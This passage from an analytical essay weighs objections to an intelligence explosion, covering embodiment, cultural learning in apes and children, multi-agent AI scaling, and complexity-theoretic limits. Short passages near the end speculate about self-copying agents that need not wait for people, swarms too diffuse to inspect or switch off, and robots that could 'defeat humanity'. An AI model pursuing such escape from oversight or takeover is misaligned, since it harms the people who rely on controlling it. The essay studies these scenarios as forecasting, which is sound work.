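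Other species need much less practice. Chicks less than a day old avoid the deep side, and so do goats as soon as they can stand. Self-produced movement seems to be part of how cats develop depth perception, but it can't be a general requirement for seeing depth. Yudkowsky offers an evolutionary explanation. A species can come to rely on any experience that its young always have, because there is no selection pressure for a substitute. He suggests that if many human children had grown up in total darkness, the retina might have evolved to generate simple shapes for the brain to practise on. Retinas do produce waves of activity before birth, which help organise the visual system.

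### What text reveals about the physical world

Language models provide a more direct test, since they can learn about roses without smelling one. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. Seven scales covered properties not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the hands or torso. Each model rated the words four times, following nearly the same instructions as the human volunteers.

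The researchers checked whether each of four models agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. The models showed no such shortfall in 16 of the 28 comparisons on the seven non-sensory scales, but in only 4 of the 24 for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement. All six of those sensory and movement results came from GPT-4.

GPT-4 had learned from images as well as text, and it improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between scales. For Gemini and PaLM, the figure was 26 per cent. Because companies change many things between models, the comparison can't isolate the effect of images. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models may have done poorly on movement because knowledge of it requires a body, or because people write less about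 how they move. If the second explanation is right, the gap is partly due to a shortage of data.

Other researchers have narrowed the gap without giving a model a body. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini extra training on human ratings and tested it on 1,572 English words. They compared the pattern of similarities between words in the model's ratings with the human pattern, and the correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724 after training. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.577 on English words, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match for movement also improved, from 0.105 to 0.345. Training in a question-and-answer format helped far less. However, people with bodies supplied all the ratings, so the improvement still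 depended on their experience.

Studies of people born blind also suggest that second-hand knowledge can replace much direct experience. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 people who had been blind from birth about the size, shape, texture and colour of animals. Their answers largely agreed with those of sighted people, except about colour, which sighted people found easiest to put into words. Kim and colleagues inferred that blind people work out much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives, instead of memorising descriptions. But people born blind can still touch, hear and move, so these results do not show that a mind can do without a body.

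None of this tests whether a system can use its knowledge. A model could rate "hammer" exactly as people do and still be unable to drive a nail, and an engineering program could calculate the force of the blow with no information about how a hammer feels. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) names embodiment as one of four ingredients that, together with language, make the greatest human achievements possible. It says that chatbots lack two things, embodiment and apparent awareness. On its account, many animals have all four ingredients and lack only complex language. A body is therefore not enough to produce science, and the list doesn't establish that every kind of science requires one.

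### How much practice robots need

The practical question is how much physical experience a machine needs and how easily it can get it. In 2018 OpenAI trained a program to turn a block to a chosen position with a robot hand. The program practised only in simulation, where it gained about a hundred years of experience in 50 hours. No simulation is exact, so the researchers varied features such as friction, weight and lighting until the program could cope with the range. It then worked on a real hand.

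The next year a similar system learned to solve a Rubik's cube after roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice, though it succeeded only about one time in five on the hardest scrambles. A person would need far less practice, but computers can run simulated years quickly for tasks they can simulate well. A machine can therefore need much more experience than a person and still get it sooner. Soft or messy materials are harder to simulate, so robots that handle them depend more on real data.

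Robots can also learn from other robots' experience. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that lets wheeled robots with two arms tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes they have never entered. Its training included about 400 hours of such robots doing housework in roughly 100 homes, but 97.6 per cent of the examples in the first phase came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and the web. The robots still made mistakes, but 400 hours is a modest amount of direct practice, and the trained model can be copied any number of times.

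In 2026 robots' abilities were still very uneven. The language models that did badly at laundry and dishes in Laurente-Ticong's benchmark had to write programs for a body they had not practised with. Their failures are evidence that general knowledge doesn't automatically bring manual skill, but weaker evidence about what a robot can learn from practice. Real robot arms improved with new control software alone, which supports Heylighen's point that ability depends on the whole system, but also shows that engineers can improve the rest of the system.

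### Which tasks the objection slows

The need for a body should slow progress most where a task requires contact with unpredictable materials, mistakes have serious consequences, and simulations are poor. Nursing, plumbing, housework and much laboratory work fit this description. A machine might be trained on all the published theory in such a field and still need months of practice with real equipment. The effect should be smallest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without physical contact.

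A researcher building AI changes a program, runs it, looks at the result and changes it again. This loop of acting and sensing can take place entirely on a computer, and an AI system that can run code can take part directly. Heylighen is probably right that a mind shut off from all feedback would learn little. But AI research provides plenty of feedback, and files, error messages and test scores can serve in place of a body's senses. Someone who thinks this is not enough needs to identify a part of AI research that requires hands, or a kind of judgement that only bodily experience can teach.

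Some parts do require physical work. People or robots have to build chip factories, install computers and supply them with power, and research on robots themselves needs data from the physical world. The objection therefore applies more strongly to an intelligence explosion that depends on ever more hardware than to one that comes from better software. Even in the hardware case, an AI system would not need its own body if it could direct people and existing machines. The time that physical experiments take would still limit it, and its dependence on the people and institutions around it might too. Heylighen's Global Brain emphasises this part of a mind's setting.

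## The objection that human intelligence is mostly cultural

Some psychologists and anthropologists think other people are the most important part of a mind's environment. They argue that humans outdo apes chiefly because humans learn from one another and keep what they learn. This view weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, which is the forecasters' best evidence that a modest change to a brain can bring an enormous gain in ability. If culture produced most of that gain, a better artificial brain might achieve much less on its own than the forecasters expect.

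### The cultural ratchet

In *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), the psychologist Michael Tomasello compared human culture to a ratchet, a device that turns forwards but can't slip back. Someone improves a tool, others copy the improvement accurately, and the next inventor starts from there. Over generations this produces cumulative culture, a body of knowledge that no single person could have invented. Chimpanzees also pass on habits, such as cracking nuts with stones, but show little sign of improving them. Tomasello attributes the difference to shared intentionality, the ability and the wish to act together with shared goals and plans.

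The anthropologist Joseph Henrich defended a similar view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). One of his examples is John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845. Ice trapped its two ships near King William Island, where Inuit had long made a living, and none of the 129 men survived. They were intelligent and had more than a year, but did not work out how to hunt seals through the ice or build snow houses. Another example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide compounds. Amazonian peoples scrape, grate, wash and boil it over several days. Someone who skipped a few steps would save work and notice nothing wrong, because the poison does its damage over years, so people who follow the tradition without understanding it do better than people who try to reason it out.

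*Limits to Learning*, a forum post that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, concludes that individual humans are hardly more intelligent than individual chimpanzees. It argues that a machine would also have to gather knowledge by trial and error, and so could not suddenly dominate the world. The post offers readers a choice between an IQ of 200 and early access to every research paper of the next fifty years. Most people would probably take the papers. But the choice compares fifty years of work by millions of researchers with an increase in one reader's intelligence, so it is little evidence of what would happen if all the researchers became more intelligent at once.

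### Children and apes on the same tests

If humans just had more general intelligence than apes, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. If humans instead have a special gift for learning from others, children should lead mainly on social tasks until schooling widens the gap. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested these predictions in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, and had grown up in close contact with people.

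An experimenter gave each participant 16 tasks, which took a total of three to five hours over several days. In the physical tasks, participants tracked a hidden reward as its container moved, chose the larger of two quantities, or reached food with a stick. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding pointing, and working out what others see and intend (theory of mind). The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

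| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

The largest difference was in social learning. *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007) describes a task in which the experimenter showed how to get food out of a tube. The children copied her, while the apes bit the tube and tried to break it. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that these skills then help children develop all their other skills.

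The tie on physical tasks is less exact than it looks. Children did clearly better than chimpanzees on three of the four causality tasks. On the fourth, using a stick as a tool, 23 per cent of children succeeded against 74 per cent of chimpanzees, but each participant had only one attempt. Without that task, the causality scores would be about 80 for children and 63 for chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human ability may be a general grasp of hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. Children's lead on social tasks also shrinks without social learning, which was tested in three trials, but it remains large, at about 69 to 49.

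A bigger problem is that the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, while the children's brains still had years of growth ahead. Herrmann and colleagues chose young children so that school wouldn't affect the results. But this means the experiment can't show how much of an adult's lead over apes comes from culture and how much from a brain that has finished growing.

The tests also probably don't measure everything a larger brain adds. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens, with brains of around 15 grams, do about as well as great apes on this kind of test. If animals with such different brains can get similar scores, the tie between children and chimpanzees is weak evidence that their brains are equally powerful.

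Other critics question the gap in social skills. *(No) Empathy for the Monkey?* (de Saint-Laurent, 2015) argues that Tomasello understated the social abilities of apes. *Information-seeking in humans and great apes* (Moore, 2025) discusses a proposal by Kliesch that the gap begins in the first year of life. Human babies are alert long before they can move around, so they spend their time watching their carers, while young chimpanzees explore. If Kliesch is right, slow physical development explains some of what Tomasello attributes to a special mental ability.

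### Group size and technology

If intelligence is largely cultural, larger groups should keep more complicated technology, even when their members are no cleverer. Henrich published a mathematical model of this in 2004. Suppose *N* learners all try to copy the most skilled person in the group. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount *α*. Results also vary, by an amount *β*, so occasionally a learner surpasses the person they copied, and this happens more often in a larger group. With a convenient choice of probability distribution, average skill changes in each generation by

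Δ*z* = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*).

A group's skill stays level when its size, *N*, equals e^(*α*/*β* − 0.577). If *α* is seven times *β*, the group needs about 620 people to keep the skill. A harder skill, with *α* nine times *β*, needs about 4,550. A smaller group gradually loses the skill, although nobody in it has become less intelligent.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people, who had stopped making bone tools and catching fish. He argued that the population had become too small to maintain these skills. Some archaeologists reply that Tasmanians gave up fish because getting other foods was a better use of their time.

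Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd looked for the same pattern in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), which counted the kinds of fishing tools in ten island societies before industrial contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. The pattern is loose, since the Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds for 8,000 people and Yap had 43 for fewer than 5,000. The sample of ten societies is also very small, and Hawaii had far more people than the rest.

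Krist Vaesen and colleagues rejected the general claim in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They pointed to studies of hunter-gatherers in which the local environment, not population size, predicted the complexity of tools. They also doubted that learners in real societies seek out the best person to copy, as Henrich's model assumes. Henrich and others answered that local population size is the wrong measure, because people also learn from neighbouring groups.

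Laboratory experiments avoid some of these problems. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at preserving the more complicated of the two designs. But in a later experiment by Derex and Boyd (2016), groups whose members could see only some of the others' work made more progress than fully connected groups, whose members tended to converge on a single approach and so lose the variety that improvement depends on.

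### Children without a culture

Chollet cited feral children, who grow up without human company, as evidence for his 2017 argument. In a passage Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI, Chollet wrote that such children "become effectively animals" and can't acquire language when they return. He admitted that the evidence was scarce, and it is also poor. The best-known story of children raised by wolves, that of Amala and Kamala in 1920s India, comes from the man who ran their orphanage, whose account later investigators found unreliable. Some doctors suspected that Victor, a boy found in the French forests around 1800, had a disability before he was abandoned.

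Better records exist for Genie, a Californian girl whose father kept her shut in a room until she was 13. After her rescue in 1970 she learned many words but never mastered ordinary grammar. Her case suggests that early contact with people is essential for some abilities. But she had suffered years of abuse and neglect, so her difficulties can't show what a healthy brain would do without culture.

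When special schools for deaf children opened in Nicaragua in the late 1970s, many pupils arrived without any shared sign language. Together they invented one, and younger pupils gave it a richer grammar. They needed one another to do this, but no adult had to teach them a finished language.

The opposite experiment, giving human culture to an ape, suggests that a human upbringing can't make up for the lack of a human brain. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home, and after years of training she could say about four words. Her vocal tract was part of the difficulty, but apes that later learned dozens or even hundreds of signs still did not develop anything like a child's grammar.

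Yudkowsky replies to Chollet that the visual cortex needs visual input to develop but isn't a blank slate, since a blank slate should adapt easily to the eyes of an octopus. He extends his evolutionary point about vision to human company, which, like visual input, nearly every child has always had. We therefore can't infer from an isolated child how much of intelligence is stored in the surrounding culture. This defeats Chollet's inference, but it doesn't show that the cultural share is small.

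### Brains that can support a culture

Culture can't accumulate improvements until brains can copy them accurately enough to preserve them, as defenders of the cultural view generally accept. Some think culture and brains drove each other's growth in a runaway process, in which larger brains could absorb more culture and a richer culture gave a greater advantage to those who could absorb it. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes this process as one of two leading explanations for the rapid changes in our lineage.

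Orangutans provide some evidence that opportunities to learn from others also select for minds that are better at learning alone. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, tested both species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better. They were also more cautious and less rough with the objects. A comparison of two species can't establish that sociability caused the difference.

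The cultural view therefore weakens the forecasters' comparison but doesn't refute it. Unlike a chimpanzee's brain, a human's can sustain cumulative culture, so a change in brains did bring an enormous gain, even if it came mostly through culture. But the gain may have been a one-time effect. Once a species can accumulate knowledge, further improvements to individual brains might matter much less.

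Machines may not need to repeat that step, because they can already copy knowledge much more accurately than people. In Henrich's model, a system that copies perfectly has an *α* of zero, so even a lone learner would not lose a skill. Copying is also much faster than teaching each new generation.

But progress in the model also depends on *β*, the variation between learners, and identical copies vary little. An agent that copies another perfectly also copies its mistakes. Machines are therefore much better than humans at keeping knowledge, but a population of copies is not automatically better at producing it.

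Researchers have begun to build artificial ratchets. *TerraLingua* (2026) explains that developers usually freeze a language model's internal settings after training, so its agents can accumulate knowledge only in lasting, shared records and tools. It adds that cumulative culture requires more than persistence and invention. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents developed new languages and passed some of them to newcomers that could not have constructed them alone. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) goes further by training agents on solutions that all their peers have verified. It reports cumulative gains on four reasoning benchmarks for groups of different models. These systems are much simpler than human culture, but they show that at least some of its mechanisms work in machines.

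### An explosion of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) draw on the cultural view to predict that intelligence will rise radically, but they reject the idea that a single machine will improve itself until it leaves everyone behind. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Language let people accumulate knowledge that no individual had to reconstruct, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over periods longer than a lifetime. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the whole system's role in the economy.

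Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each a different part of the work, and combine the results. A copy that got stuck could create a further group. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" and say that the explosion has already begun. They also treat language models as a continuation of human culture, since developers train the models on what people have written.

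Their history is plausible, but they play down changes in individual brains. They write that primate intelligence scaled with the size of social groups and not with the difficulty of the habitat. But Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017) compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than group size did. The history of writing and law also doesn't show that only social change can raise intelligence, because human brains changed little in that period and large improvements could only come from organisation. Engineers can change an AI system's design as well as its organisation.

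### Conversations inside reasoning models

Evans and colleagues cite an experiment on reasoning models as evidence that intelligence is social even within one machine. These language models write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and developers train them by rewarding correct answers. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) claim in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that the written reasoning often resembles a conversation between people with different views, and that this helps the models to reason. Evans and Agüera y Arcas also co-wrote that paper.

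Kim and colleagues collected written reasoning by two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and several ordinary chat models on 8,262 problems. They used another language model to count four conversational behaviours in the text: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting views against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its chat counterpart's to contain repeated questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain repeated shifts in perspective. These behaviours were more common on harder problems.

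The same judging model also estimated how many voices each text contained. To check this method, the researchers gave the model transcripts of real debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true counts, and when there were two speakers, it assigned 82 per cent of the words correctly. This shows that the model can separate real speakers, but it can't show that a text written by one model contains separate perspectives.

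To test cause and effect, Kim and colleagues altered the internal activity of a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of recognisable features, and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They strengthened or weakened this feature while the model worked on 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, each of which required it to reach a target number, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent and increased all four conversational behaviours.

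This is good evidence that the chosen feature, which signals surprise, affects performance on these puzzles, but weaker evidence that a society of viewpoints does. The model also checked its answers more often, tried more alternatives and set more intermediate goals. The surprise signal may just prompt it to look again, which a lone thinker can do. Other conversational features, chosen at random, beat random non-conversational ones by only about 4 percentage points. Weakening the surprise feature made the model less conversational, yet accuracy fell only to 23.8 per cent, a smaller loss than would be expected if conversation were essential to its reasoning.

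In a further experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on similar puzzles, rewarding it for correct answers and the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent, and its conversational behaviour increased without any direct reward. Before this training, the researchers also showed some models example dialogues and others single-voice solutions to the same problems. After 40 steps, the dialogue group was at about 38 per cent accuracy and the other group at about 28. In a second model family, the dialogue group reached 40 per cent after 150 steps, while the other group stayed around 18. But in the first family, a model that had seen no examples eventually caught up with the dialogue group. Dialogue seems to help small models learn faster, at least on simple tasks.

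Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts" for the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because the interventions used small models and mostly one arithmetic game, while the findings about the large models are correlations. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind imitating a discussion. If a single model can get the benefits of debate, the result is also consistent with expecting one powerful machine.

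### How well minds combine

Yudkowsky cites a chess game as evidence that human minds combine badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played online against a team called "the World". More than 50,000 people took part, with a day to vote on each move, and Kasparov won after 62 moves and about four months. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky suggests that the team was held back because human speech is slow.

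The game also supports the opposite view. An average member of the team would have lost quickly to Kasparov, but the World gave him a long, difficult game, and he said he had put more effort into it than into any other. He could also read the team's analysis, because its discussion was public. Voting is a crude way to combine minds, since a careful argument and a casual guess count equally. The game shows that thousands of brains are not thousands of times better than one at chess, but much of the loss may come from the method of combining them.

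People can reason very well together when a correct answer is easy to recognise once someone explains it. David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) gave students a well-known logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Of the students working alone, 9 per cent solved it, compared with 75 per cent of small groups that discussed it.

AI agents can exchange messages faster than people, but speed alone doesn't make them work well together. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of 260 arrangements of agents, covering nine models and six benchmarks. Using a team improved results when a single agent's accuracy was below about 45 per cent and worsened them when it was higher. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as the number of agents increased, while communication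 overhead grew with the square of that number.

One reason is that copies of the same model tend to agree. If *n* answers all correlate with one another at *ρ*, together they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 among five copies of a small reasoning model after they debated. By this formula, the five were worth about 1.01 independent agents. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found that debate can even destroy knowledge. With ten copies, the share of questions that at least one of them answered correctly fell from 75 to 73 per cent after debate, but stayed at 75 when each reviewed its own answer alone.

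These results count against any forecast in which a million copies are a million times as capable as one, but they don't show that machine teams must fail. Voting without debate can help, and *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) cites steady gains from it on programming problems. Several of the experiments used small models and questions that one agent can answer in a single attempt. Research involves many separate tasks that agents could divide among themselves. The agents could also preserve variety by working apart before comparing results, as the partly connected human groups did.

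### What a plural explosion would look like

The plural view fits Good's argument if we replace his ultraintelligent machine with an organisation of machines. Such an organisation could design better agents, or better ways for agents to cooperate, and the improved organisation could then do the same. The self-amplifying capacity in Chalmers's argument can also belong to a group. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky says it matters little whether a system is one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursues its goals coherently when viewed from outside.

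Chollet argued that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, and that one such AI could not build a better one alone, just as no single human could. Yudkowsky answers that this argument needs a reason why a single system can't go further than civilisation has gone. Deep Blue did so in chess, and AlphaGo Zero did so in Go. *Limits to Learning* replies that Go is exceptional, because a program can generate unlimited practice by playing itself, while most knowledge about the world comes from slow trial and error. This is a serious limit for a lone machine, but the post also says that groups gather experience much better than individuals do. Many agents could run trials at the same time and share the results, though they would still have to wait for trials that are slow or must follow one another.

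Adding more agents would probably not be enough to cause a rapid rise in intelligence. In Henrich's formula, doubling the population adds the same amount, 0.69*β*, to each generation's progress whether it starts with a thousand agents or a billion. A rapid rise would therefore need agents that are individually better, more varied or better organised, or that pass on improvements more quickly.

The speed of a singularity would also depend on how much of the work people still have to do. Evans and colleagues expect humans to remain part of the system, and if every important step needs human judgement, people will set the pace. But an agent that copies itself and combines the results doesn't have to wait for anyone, and Evans and colleagues don't explain why the human share of the work should stay large.

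An intelligence explosion spread across many AI agents would pose a different control problem from one in a single machine. Evans and colleagues warn that policies designed to stop a single self-improving machine may target a technology that never exists. They want institutions in which AI systems with different purposes check one another, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring software. But with many agents, there is no single machine to inspect or switch off, and auditors that are copies of the agents they audit might share their blind spots.

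## The objection that thinking has computational limits

Adding agents or speeding them up gives a machine more computing power, but some problems get so much harder as they get larger that extra power barely helps. If minds have to solve problems of this kind, even an enormous machine might be only slightly better at them than a person. This objection comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require.

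### How problems outgrow computers

Suppose a host knows which of her acquaintances dislike each other and wants to invite as many as possible without including any such pair. Each acquaintance is either invited or not, so *n* acquaintances give 2ⁿ possible guest lists. The table shows how long a computer would take to check them all at a billion lists a second.

| Acquaintances | Possible lists | Time needed |
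|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 70 | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more acquaintances in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Some methods are better than checking every list, but all known methods take exponential time on the hardest cases. A problem is intractable if its computing time grows too fast with its size to be feasible. Computer scientists usually count polynomial growth, such as *n*² or *n*³, as feasible. A method that took *n*³ steps would need only a million for 100 acquaintances.

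Checking that a proposed list of 20 guests contains no two enemies is easy, even when finding such a list is hard. Computer scientists use P for the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP for those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. If P and NP were the same, some algorithm could solve enormous sudokus, break the best encryption and automate mathematical proofs, according to Quanta Magazine (2023). Most computer scientists believe P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

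Walsh uses these results to argue against the singularity. Even exponential growth in a machine's performance can't keep up with a problem whose difficulty grows faster than exponentially, and no amount of growth will let it solve a problem that no algorithm can solve. He accepts that AI systems often use heuristics, or rules of thumb, to deal with problems that are intractable in the worst case. But heuristics have limits too, and he expects that even a superhuman intelligence will fail on some problems when approximate answers are enough.

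### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle. But they say they have proved that producing one by learning from data is intractable.

Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples from a distribution *D* of situations paired with what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program definitely exists.

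Each situation *s* is a string of up to *n* bits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains those that a person might show in situation *s*. Given a maximum program length *K*, Dr Ingenia has to find a program *A* for which

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + *ε*(*n*),

and she has to succeed with probability at least *δ*(*n*). The fraction |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| is the success rate of random guessing. Both *ε* and *δ* can be tiny, provided that they don't shrink faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in every situation, so guessing works 1 per cent of the time. If *n* is 100 and *ε* is 1/*n*², a program passes with a success rate of 1.01 per cent.

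Real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia and want much better results. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore treat the difficulty of Dr Ingenia's task as a lower bound for that of the real one.

The proof is a reduction, which shows that a fast method for one problem would also solve another problem already known to be intractable. The other problem here is Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples that pair a string *x* with a single bit *y*, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program predicts *y* from *x* every time, or no program of the permitted length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but it follows from a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable, under standard assumptions. The reduction then goes as follows:

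1. Suppose that a learning method *M* solves Dr Ingenia's problem in polynomial time.
2. Give *M* samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with each *x* as a situation and each *y* as the behaviour.
3. Test the program that *M* produces on fresh samples. Repeat the process many times and keep the best program.
4. If a perfect program exists, the best one found will very probably beat chance. If not, none can. The test result therefore gives the answer.

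Since *M* would solve an intractable problem quickly, no such *M* can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They say the same of models of language, reasoning or perception, because people can use each of these abilities in an unlimited range of situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because if it were feasible to make and join the pieces, it would be feasible to make the whole. They think that users who find a system very human-like haven't tested it critically enough.

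### What the proof leaves out

The proof uses *D* in two senses. In the story of Dr Ingenia, *D* is human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance. The proof therefore shows only that some patterns are easy to compute but infeasible to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

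Guerzhoy supports this with a reductio. If we replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "the labels of the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection for testing image recognition, every step still holds. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, but neural networks have been doing it since 2012. A similar substitution would "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

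The Ingenia theorem therefore doesn't set a lower bound on the difficulty of real engineering. Van Rooij and colleagues made Dr Ingenia's task easier than real engineering in several ways, but they also made it harder by requiring a method that works on every distribution, when real engineers need one that works on people. Engineers can also choose a method with a suitable inductive bias, meaning a built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. For example, networks that detect the same small features all over an image learn from photographs especially well. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, the Ingenia theorem matters little when the world has a known structure.

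A defender could answer that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary, because people can tackle almost any problem and can even carry out an algorithm step by step. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this. Learning is easier if the data include the written steps, but without them the task may become unnatural, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. A simpler reply is that people can't solve Perfect-vs-Chance either, so the generality of human intelligence doesn't come from an ability to learn every pattern that a computer can produce.

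The authors have stressed that their *D* isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it efficiently. Guerzhoy considers this restriction too weak, since it still allows strings of symbols that no person would produce. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest again tell psychologists to treat AI systems as decoys that can't scale. They reason that developers build every system within hours, months or years, which isn't enough time to reproduce the range of human thought. But this argument holds only if human behaviour is one of the intractable cases, which the theorem failed to establish.

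Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from natural history, without claiming to have proved that human-level AI is feasible. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language, so if producing such creatures is intractable, either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This is suggestive, but evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, while van Rooij and colleagues are mainly concerned with the next few decades. Their theorem also covers learning from recordings of human behaviour, which is not how evolution worked.

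Even a sound version of the theorem would not rule out an intelligence explosion, because the theorem concerns machines that behave like people, and an intelligence explosion needs machines that are good at designing machines.

### Useful answers to intractable problems

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues more broadly in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that every step of the usual argument is doubtful or false. That argument is that most tasks requiring intelligence are intractable, so the best mind can solve only slightly larger problems than the next best. It therefore gains only slightly larger rewards, which add up to little in the long run.

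Complexity results usually describe how hard it is to find an exact answer in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 points, and by 2007 they had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, which would be close enough for most delivery companies.

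People can also change a problem instead of solving it. A warehouse robot may be worse than a worker at finding its way, but its owners can put barcodes on the floor to guide it. Spies rarely break strong encryption by solving the mathematical problem behind it. Branwen lists methods the US National Security Agency uses instead, including stealing keys, intercepting computers in the post and exploiting faulty software.

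Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as how fast a particular machine runs. One mind can handle much larger problems than another even when both face the same exponential growth. The host might manage 15 acquaintances with a pencil, while a computer manages several times as many. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving NP problems efficiently, because "they'd merely need to be smarter than us" and have better heuristics.

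Small advantages can also matter a great deal. If two firms compete for a contract, the one with the slightly better plan may get all the work. Branwen argues that such advantages can compound, and that many copies of a machine can gain them at the same time.

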